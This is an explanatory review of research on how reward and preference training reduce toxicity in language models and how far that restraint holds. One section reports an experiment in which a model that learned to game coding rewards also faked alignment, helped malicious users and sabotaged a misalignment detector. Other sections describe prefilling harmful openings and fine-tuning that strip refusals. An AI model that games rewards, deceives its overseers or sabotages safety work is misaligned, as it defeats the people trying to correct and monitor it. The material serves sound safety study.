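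Patching all four groups reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma and more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted in the direction that increases toxicity. Patching only those neurons made all four models more toxic, and raised GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.853. The calculated contributions therefore predict how patching changes the toxicity of the text.

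Toxicity may have several directions, and Yang and colleagues separated three in GPT-2, for obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these and away from at least one other, and took this as a complication for their groups. This caveat is less worrying than it looks, because three coin tosses also give a mixed result 75% of the time. The figure is therefore what one would expect if a vector's alignment with each direction were unrelated to its alignment with the others. A single probe could still miss an increase in milder insults in a model that has learned to swear less.

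Several of the original claims still hold. The value vectors barely changed in any of the four models, with cosine similarities of 0.99, and the models could still produce toxic text. The toxic neurons did become less active in GPT-2, and reactivating seven of them was enough to bring toxicity back. But suppressing these neurons does not account for most of the improvement, contrary to the original explanation. Activating a few neurons can cause toxic text even though suppressing them does little to prevent it, because many other neurons push in the same direction.

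### Lowering toxicity without retraining

Yang and colleagues also used their account to reduce toxicity without DPO. Their method, called activation editing, leaves the model's parameters alone and changes neurons' activations while the model writes. In the version they favoured, they selected 55% of the neurons in each group, choosing those most closely aligned with the probe, and changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction lowers toxicity. This needs a probe but no preference pairs. The toxicity scores were:

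| Model | Untrained | DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

Editing matched DPO at reducing toxicity in Llama and did better in the other three models. DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, while editing left it almost unchanged. But editing reduced the overlap between Llama's continuations and the real Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO reduced it only to 0.221.

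A cruder version that didn't require training a probe worked nearly as well. The researchers averaged the stored vectors of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With this direction and 60% of the neurons, toxicity came within about 0.03 of DPO's result in every model, and was lower than DPO's in two of them. Since ten words were enough to roughly match DPO, much of DPO's improvement on this test probably came from less swearing. Detoxify reacts strongly to profanity, and the prompts tend to elicit it, so the scores would barely show whether a model had also become less contemptuous.

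### Evidence from reward models and PPO

Both studies used DPO on artificial pairs, so they can't show what happens when a policy learns from a reward model's scores. The closest experiment with PPO concerns sentiment. In a student project, *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive text, with rewards from a classifier trained on film reviews. The average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

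The internal changes were much like those from DPO. Almost all the altered weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their values before training, and the value vectors most associated with negative sentiment still promoted words such as "useless" and "mediocre". The model as a whole promoted negative words less, but some of the ten most negative value vectors were more active after training. This fits the distributed account better than the idea that training switches off particular neurons. Reactivating the negative vectors lowered the sentiment score from 0.80 to 0.43, reversing about 70% of the gain.

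Negative film reviews differ from abuse, and GPT-2 is a small model, so the experiment only makes it more likely that PPO training against a toxicity scorer would leave similar traces. For general preference training, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that toxicity rose slightly after training on written examples, then fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was probably within the margin of error, so there is little point in searching a model for its cause.

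Scalena and colleagues compared fine-tuning on written objections to hateful messages with reward training, using a hate-speech classifier as the reward. To see what had changed besides the text, they looked at how their two chat models used the prompts. For every token a model wrote, they calculated how strongly each prompt token had influenced it and scaled these influences to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy, which is high when the influence is spread evenly and low when a few tokens have most of it. With four prompt tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if all have equal influence and 0.17 if one has 97% of the influence and the others 1% each.

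Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly over the prompt. Reinforcement learning barely changed the distribution, although it reduced the share of toxic replies nearly as much as fine-tuning did. The models trained with rewards may still have reacted to the same few words in a hateful message but answered them less rudely.

The evidence for this is thin. The reward training lowered the share of toxic replies by only two or three percentage points, so a large internal change would have been surprising. Entropy also measures only how concentrated the influence is, not which words have it. If influence shifted from an insult to the name of the person insulted, entropy could stay the same.

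### Attention heads that carry toxic signals

Yang and colleagues looked only at neurons, but attention heads also write to the residual stream. In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues tried to identify the heads that cause toxic output, rather than those that only correlate with it. A head can correlate with toxicity because it responds to a topic that attracts abuse.

The researchers' criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic with a head's toxic signal present and harmless with it absent. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the researchers estimated a lower bound. They used a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and 32 numbers summarising what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. They don't claim that this proves causation, because a topic or style that the 32 numbers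 miss could still distort the estimate.

They then shifted the outputs of the selected heads towards the average for harmless paraphrases. With 36 heads in Llama 3 8B, toxicity on prompts derived from ToxiGen fell from 0.250 to 0.183. The older method, which selects heads by how accurately a probe can read toxicity from them, gave 0.208. Human raters also found less toxicity, with average ratings of 0.240 before the intervention, 0.203 with the older method and 0.184 with the new one. But they rated only 60 outputs, so the drop from 0.240 to 0.184 amounts to three or four outputs.

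Wang and colleagues also trained the selected heads, which they describe as permanently unlearning toxicity. Without any steering, this lowered the score by 0.030 to 0.220, a smaller change than the 0.034 by which the untrained model's score varied. The description is also doubtful because the training rewards the heads for being more necessary and sufficient for toxicity. That should concentrate the model's toxic signal in a few places, where later steering can reach it, but there is no obvious reason it would remove the signal.

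Other experiments confirm that the choice of heads matters in models of this size. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reversed the outputs of 8 to 32 selected heads in a Mistral model and got fewer toxic continuations. Reversing random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it.

The toxic signal is less concentrated in a few heads in a larger model. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) translated each head's output into the words it promotes and counted the toxic ones. In Llama 3 8B, five heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic signal, and switching off the 15 most toxic heads cut toxicity by 16.7%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the top five accounted for only about 10%. Switching off the top 15 cut toxicity by 4.1%, against 0.5% for random heads, a gap the researchers treat as no difference because they used only 40 prompts. The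 larger model has five times as many heads, so 15 is a smaller share of them, which makes the comparison slightly unfair.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also intervened in other parts of the models, and found that the places where toxicity was easiest to see were often poor places to reduce it. In the 8B model, the outputs of the MLP blocks showed the least toxicity of the six kinds of component they examined, yet changing them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. The inputs to the same blocks looked highly toxic, but changing them made the text worse. In GPT-2, changing the input to the attention heads worked best, though this had almost no effect in the 8B model. Similarly, the 256 neurons that looked most toxic in the DPO studies explained little of DPO's effect.

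None of these studies compared the heads before and after reward training, so they don't show which heads a toxicity reward would change. They do show where toxic text can come from, and that this varies between models.

### Whether a bypassed capability means a superficial change

Yang and colleagues argue that because DPO spreads its effect across so many neurons, the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring them back. They didn't test small disruptions, and the same finding could support the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 239,000 neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO. If they all mattered about equally, damaging 1% of them at random would undo about 1% of their combined effect. Undoing most of it would take a coordinated change to a large number of neurons, which further training might produce but random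 damage would not.

The small weight changes are also weak evidence that the effect is superficial, because the training discourages large ones. The DPO loss is measured relative to the reference model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this kept the changes small and widely spread. They contrast their result with other researchers' experiments, where fine-tuning without such a penalty made larger changes, concentrated in the last layers.

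The penalty is a reasonable but untested explanation for why the weights moved so little. It applies to the model's output probabilities and limits the weights only indirectly. The preferred continuations were also GPT-2's own most probable text, so the model had almost nothing to learn except to avoid toxicity, and training stopped early. Toxicity still fell by more than half while the cosine similarities stayed above 0.99. The distance that weights move is evidently a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, and an even poorer guide to how long the change will last.

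Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested superficiality more directly and on larger models that had gone through a developer's full training. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B with Meta's chat versions. They froze each base model and trained only an adjustment to its final linear layer, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token, to imitate the chat model's probabilities. They counted whatever the adjusted model could now do as superficial.

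On ToxiGen prompts, the 7B model's toxicity score fell from 0.77 to 0.00, the same as the chat version's, and the 13B model's fell from 0.85 to 0.00. The adjusted 7B model solved 14% of the mathematics problems, up from 3.7%, but the chat version solved 23%. In one example, the adjusted model set out its working neatly, as the chat model would, but added the numbers wrongly. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for toxicity but not for reasoning.

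The experiment shows that restraint on these prompts is easy to copy, but not that Meta's training changed only the last layer or that the copy would be as robust as the original. Changing the last layer can work only if the base model's residual stream already distinguished the situations that call for restraint before anyone trained it to behave differently. The test was also easy to pass, since putting a few example answers in the prompt, without any training, brought both base models to 0.00 as well. The chat model, the base model with an adjusted last layer and the base model prompted with examples therefore all got the same score, but they could behave very differently under harder conditions.

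Reactivation experiments have a similar limit. They show that a person who can alter a model's internal numbers can make it toxic again, which matters for models that anyone can download, but they don't show how the model responds to an ordinary user, who can change only the prompt. Keeping knowledge of toxic language is also not enough to make a change superficial, because the model needs that knowledge for moderation and translation and would be worse at both without it.

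Some researchers want to remove a model's knowledge of toxicity because it can be recovered. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* trains a model until a second network can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the internal features of each token. A separate penalty protects the model's general language ability. This addresses recovery more directly than DPO does, but it erases features that a model would also use to detect that a reply is insulting.

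Anand and Getzen tried a simpler approach, adding a reward for changing the ten value vectors most associated with negative sentiment. When the reward was too strong, the model's language broke down. They found no setting that both removed the negative associations and kept the text stable, though they searched only briefly.

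## Where the trained restraint holds and where it gives way

A toxic capability that survives training matters most if ordinary changes in conditions bring it back. Researchers have tested models beyond the opening words of a reply, after further training for another purpose, and on tasks and languages that the safety training didn't cover. Most of this work measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a burglary, rather than whether its language is toxic. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the evidence about refusals applies only partly to toxicity.

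### The opening words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. A model can therefore earn most of the reward in safety training by making a few opening words more likely.

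Qi and colleagues compared the trained and pretrained models token by token to find where in an answer the training had changed the model. They took a harmful answer to each instruction, gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' probability distributions for token k. They repeated this for every k. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

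*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of a reply and 0.5 later. A divergence of 1.8 means that the tokens the trained model writes are on average about six times as likely as they were under the pretrained model, while 0.5 means they are only 1.6 times as likely.

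The restraint is weak once a reply has begun harmfully. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it generated the opening itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, that rose to 57%.

It is less clear that toxicity training has this weakness. The standard toxicity prompts are half-sentences, which leave no natural place for a refusal, and many are already hostile. A policy trained on them is therefore trained to continue hostile text without adding to the hostility. But researchers usually score only the next 20 tokens, so the scores don't show what happens in the third paragraph of a long reply.

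### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that the training data lack replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, because people don't write example replies that way. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

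Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a mathematical argument. Let h_t be the expected harm of a reply once its first t tokens are fixed. The contribution of position t to the training gradient is then the average of

Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})),

where ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make token y_t more likely. If every choice of y_t leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to teach at that position. Young measures how much each position matters by the average variance of h_t given the earlier tokens. These variances add up to the total variance of harm across replies.

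Suppose half of a model's replies open with a refusal and are harmless, while 90% of the others are harmful. The variance in harmfulness is then 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The opening accounts for 0.45² = 0.2025 of this, or 82%, and the hundreds of tokens that follow account for the other 18%.

Rudeness need not work this way. If a reply has ten sentences and each has an independent 5% chance of containing an insult, the first sentence accounts for 8% of the variance in whether the reply is toxic and the last for 12%. By Young's reasoning, a toxicity reward should affect the whole reply. Its effect would be shallow only where the opening settles the tone, for instance where a model either declines to comment on a group or begins a rant.

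Young's conclusion that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it is carried out, is too strong. The gradient at later tokens is exactly zero only if the opening fully determines whether the reply is harmful, and the calculation of where training ends up assumes that each position has its own parameters. Real models share parameters across positions, so a change that training makes for the first token can also affect the fiftieth. The measured divergence late in a reply is small but not zero.

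Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a related explanation for DPO and for training on written refusals. After "I cannot help with", the pretrained model already gives the rest of a refusal a high probability, so it has little left to learn from those tokens. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is at most a constant times √(2ε). But in the two Llama models they measured, these probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound no longer guarantees a small gradient, so the measurements agree with the direction of the argument but don't meet its assumptions.

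Bach and colleagues instead blame the way language models learn in general. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive a signal from many parts of the loss, while the signal for later tokens weakens. But pretraining uses the same kind of loss and still teaches models to write coherent text hundreds of tokens long. The accounts by Young and by Lyu and colleagues better explain why safety training in particular should fade.

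The reward may also add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated in the early tokens. They tested this by training reward models and DPO policies on truncated responses. A reward model that learned mostly from openings would do little to penalize a reply that starts politely and ends in contempt.

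### Teaching a model to recover

The direct remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they began the reply with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. The resulting texts are abrupt and hardly coherent, so they don't appear in ordinary training data. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

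After this training, the model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases when the first five tokens were harmful, down from 42%, and in 4.5% when the first 40 were, down from 57%. The KL divergence rose over the later tokens, as intended. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the trained model's answers won slightly less often, 49.5% of the time compared with 51.8% before the training.

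Young's version adds a penalty whenever the model fails to write a "recovery token", such as "Sorry", after a harmful beginning. If the pretrained model would write one with probability p₀, the best policy under the penalty writes one with probability

σ(log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + b),

where b is the strength of the penalty at that position. With p₀ = 1% and b = 5, the probability rises to 60%. But Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which begins a great many sentences that aren't refusals. A model could avoid much of the penalty by writing "I" and carrying on as before, so a developer would need a better test of recovery than a list of words.

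Lyu and colleagues argue that training a model to recover from a bad start is not enough, since a reply can also turn harmful in the middle. They compare several points in a reply, pick the one from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to return to its refusal from there. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives further evidence that standard objectives can affect later tokens. It arranges DPO training in stages and uses no recovery examples. Over tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses, its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0 across three models with staged training, compared with 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

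Recovery is less useful for toxicity, because a model that apologises after an insult has still insulted someone, whereas one that breaks off an explanation of how to commit a crime may have withheld the dangerous part. Recovery training could still stop a model from adding more insults after the first, though none of these studies tested it on toxic language.

### Training for another purpose

Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and the data usually have nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured what this does to toxicity itself. They took six small models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and gave them one pass through Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA, a cheap method that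 trains a small set of added parameters. Then they gave each model 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts and many chosen to be severely toxic. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a hate-speech classifier rated as toxic:

| Model | Pretrained only | Developer's version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
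| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Training on harmless data undid between 85% and 90% of the developers' reduction in toxicity for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its pretrained version. Only Llama 2 showed no credible change, though it also started with the highest toxicity rate.

As with the reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested, the restraint was real but didn't last, and it can't all be attributed to reward training. The classifier detects hatred of particular groups, which is narrower than rudeness.

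Refusals can collapse even faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting share to zero, but the same 100 examples then raised it to 85.7% or 59.6%, depending on the amount of extra training. When fine-tuned with LoRA instead, the original model fulfilled 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

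Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild. That is fair for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell from 74.3% to 69.7% while the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. It is harder to accept for Llama, whose score on the same test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and to 28.0% after 5,000 examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the apparent fragility of Llama's safety comes from heavy-handed fine-tuning that damaged the whole model.

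Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of compliance with harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests. Inside the fine-tuned Llama, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but this result is of limited use as evidence because the model does almost no further processing between that state and the next word.

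The content of the new data matters more than the act of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the human answers to the same questions. The random seed also affected the results. After four passes through Dolly, runs of the small Llama that differed only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. The paper calls its models instruction-tuned but links to versions that have only been pretrained, so it is uncertain how much trained restraint they had before fine-tuning.

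Fraser and colleagues also scored the models' answers to requests for hate speech with Perspective. As fine-tuning went on, the small Llama fulfilled more unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little. One answer that counted as fulfilling a hateful request was essentially harmless. In a Mistral model, both the average and the worst toxicity rose. Hawkins and colleagues found similarly mixed results among models that users had altered to refuse less. One such version of Gemma 2 2B gave toxic answers to 0.8% of prompts, hardly more than the 0.6% for Google's version, while an "uncensored" Llama 2 7B reached 10%, up from 6.3%. A lower refusal rate after fine-tuning can therefore signal higher toxicity, but it doesn't measure it.

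### Protecting the tokens behind a refusal

If refusals depend on a few early tokens, a developer can try to hold those tokens steady while the rest of the model learns. Qi and colleagues multiplied the ordinary training signal for each token by

w = 2σ(−β_t log[π(y_t) / π_original(y_t)]),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model makes a token more likely than the original did. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token has become 4.5 times as likely, its weight is below 0.1 if it is the second token of a reply but still 0.93 if it is the tenth.

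Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations raised harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% with ordinary training, but only to 3.2% with the weights, and the summaries were almost as good. The weights reduced performance more in school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with them and 41.7% without. Ordinary training had raised harmful answers only to 3.3% on that task, so there was little loss of restraint to prevent. Gemma lost little restraint on any of the three harmless tasks, with or without the weights.

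Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of positions. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

1. A model with safety training writes safe replies to harmful questions. At every position, the researchers compare the probability it gives to each token in the vocabulary with the probability under the pretrained version.
2. They average the differences and keep the 50 tokens that safety training favoured most. "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but" are among the top ten.
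3. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the relative probabilities of these 50 tokens close to those in the original model, most strictly for the tokens with the largest differences. The other tokens can change freely.
4. Harmful text in the training data would distort the original model's probabilities too, so the method mixes in a second set, computed without showing the model the prompt.

Raising the scores of the 50 tokens in the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B cut the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to 50 random tokens made almost no difference.

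The main tests of PACT simulate sabotage by including 500 harmful examples among 5,000. After such training on a news-sorting task, Qwen's instruction-tuned version gave harmful answers to 95% of one set of test questions. With PACT, the rate was 13.5%, and sorting accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. After training on mathematics with PACT, the rate was 29.5%, far above the original 7%. When the news data contained nothing harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate only from 7% to 8%. PACT lowered it to 6% but reduced sorting accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%, a poor trade-off for a company with clean data.

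The type of fine-tuning probably explains the contrast with the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw. Fine-tuning a model with LoRA to sort news changes it much less than retraining all its parameters on general instructions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* adds a theoretical reason not to rely on a safe start. Even if the first updates avoid the parameters that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can push later updates towards those parameters. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage.

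PACT would be hard to adapt to toxicity because civil sentences, unlike refusals, don't share a small vocabulary. Developers could instead try to keep slurs improbable, but like a word filter, this would miss polite contempt. A simpler precaution is to test for toxicity after each round of fine-tuning and repeat some of the original training if the rate has risen.

### Good behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks

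Restraint can also depend on the kind of task. The best-known case comes from an experiment that Anthropic and Redwood Research published in November 2025. It concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, rather than toxic language. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes the abstract and the researchers' summary.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either made-up documents or the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, a form of reward hacking, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the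 researchers asked it to work on the code for their project, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It still tried to sabotage the research. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

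Using more varied prompts in the RLHF training reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with cheating, and so did closing the loopholes. When cheating worked only half the time, there was roughly half as much of this misbehaviour. Deleting examples of cheating from the training data did not help. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer went against what its developers had asked for.

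In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of the experiment with four openly available models. When the prompt described three loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew of the loopholes only from about 70,000 made-up documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not.

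Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The four Olmo runs with documents had overall misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across the tests. Most of the increase came from a single test, on framing a colleague, where one run reached 65%. The documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before the coding stage, which Anthropic had not seen, so cheating wasn't the only cause. In another setting, which combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but became less misaligned than a comparison version that couldn't cheat. The institute stopped training after the coding stage, so it did not test whether RLHF would improve behaviour only in chat.

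These experiments show that a reward can change behaviour on the kind of prompt used in training and leave it unchanged elsewhere. They don't suggest that a toxicity reward makes models misaligned, or that a model that is civil in chat will be abusive as an agent. Toxicity training has often used a narrow range of prompts, mostly half-sentences from the web or chat messages. A developer whose model will write emails or comments on code should include such tasks in training and test the model on them separately.

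### From English to other languages

The change from one language to another is the clearest case in which trained restraint carries over. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models with DPO, using the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had created for GPT-2. They then had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each. These are the average toxicity probabilities by Perspective's scores:

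| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The researchers attribute the smaller gains in the larger models to the training method, which adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters. As with DPO in English, the text became less predictable to another model, and the larger models' continuations became less varied. BLOOM 7.1B did about as well as before on knowledge and reasoning tests in the four languages tested.

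DPO training in English carries over to other languages partly because the languages share neurons. Li and colleagues found that the same neurons responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words in several languages, so lowering their activations in English also lowered them in the other languages. These neurons explain only part of DPO's effect, but a change spread over many neurons could carry over in the same way if the languages share them.

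Transfer in mGPT was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was generally better for languages in which a model could use its internal representations to match English sentences to their translations. Developers can run this matching test without collecting toxic text to identify languages that are likely to need their own training data. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which used written examples instead of preference pairs, similarly found better transfer between languages with similar scripts and for languages common in the pretraining data.

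The figures for individual languages are less certain than the averages, because Perspective is biased between languages and may miss toxic Hindi both before and after training. But scoring errors in a few languages can't explain an average fall from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Refusals have transferred less well across languages. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model in English to refuse malicious requests gave limited protection in other languages, including Chinese, for which training data are plentiful. One possible reason is that avoiding insults mostly requires a model to make certain words less likely, while refusing requires it to recognise what a request is for and respond with a particular kind of sentence. A company that does safety training only in English can reasonably hope for less abusive output in Spanish, but it should test refusals in Spanish before relying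 on them.

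## Changing the pretraining data instead of rewarding the outputs

Reward training starts from a model that has already learned to write insults. GPT-2 still produced toxic text after further training on harmless documents, so Gehman and colleagues asked whether a language model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data. If it can't, changing that data might work better than rewarding outputs. Developers can delete toxic text, keep it with a label, or add more of it so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough for later training to suppress it. Each option requires pretraining a new model, which costs far more than DPO on an existing one.

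### Deleting toxic text

A mild filter reduces toxicity only a little. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and replaced the 4.14% that Perspective scored above 0.5 with harmless ones. This lowered toxicity probability by an average of 17% across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The filter probably missed insults in long, mostly civil samples. DeepMind's much stricter filter worked better but made the model worse at predicting text by and about minorities.

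Filtering can also weaken a model's ability to recognise toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most heavily filtered versions wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. The version trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, was the best at identifying toxicity. A filter that removed 24% of the documents also lowered average performance on question answering by about 2%.

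Some of that loss may come from having less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the effect of having less text from the effect of removing toxic text in small models. Deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, slightly reduced performance and significantly reduced bias. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance as much but reduced bias less.

The damage may also depend on how much surrounding text the filter removes along with the unwanted part. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. The resulting models recognised the filtered subject almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as models grew. Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse questions about the subject, whereas document filtering made it harder. These experiments concern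 technical knowledge, and toxicity would be harder to filter this way because an insult can consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own.

Whatever the filter's scale, its errors affect the model, and outsiders often can't check them. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that developers who filtered data with toxicity classifiers often used proprietary ones.

### Keeping toxic text with a label

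In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the toxic text in the training data and labelled it. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. Quark uses the same idea, but only after ordinary pretraining. Text from the model pretrained on labelled data had an average toxicity of 0.0011, against 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining, and the model did about as well on language tests. Filtering out toxic text came second. The comparison is circular because Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the results.

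The researchers also took the ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its pretraining and used labelled text only from then on. Both versions were more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout. This suggests that starting early helps, but the model trained with labels throughout also received two to ten times as much labelled text. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left out the results because it performed worse than supervised fine-tuning. The paper therefore doesn't include a measured comparison with RLHF.

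In theory, labels and rewards can lead to the same model. Suppose an ordinary model writes text x with probability p(x), and the scorer classifies a share g of its output as good. A perfectly trained labelled model, given the "good" marker, writes each good text with probability p(x)/g and never writes a bad one. If good text gets a reward of 1 and bad text 0, reward training approaches the same probabilities as β shrinks towards zero.

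Labelling therefore keeps the scorer's errors, but a two-way label avoids the over-optimisation that a faulty graded score can cause. In the earlier example with three possible replies, labelling the veiled insult "good" would work like the cap on scores. The insult would remain, but it would gain no advantage over the harmless reply.

Prabhumoye and colleagues added plain-English labels to the pretraining data, such as "This is a non-toxic post", and cut toxicity probability by 61%. Most of the reduction depended on putting the label in the prompt as well, because the model had learned to write differently on request and its default behaviour had changed much less.

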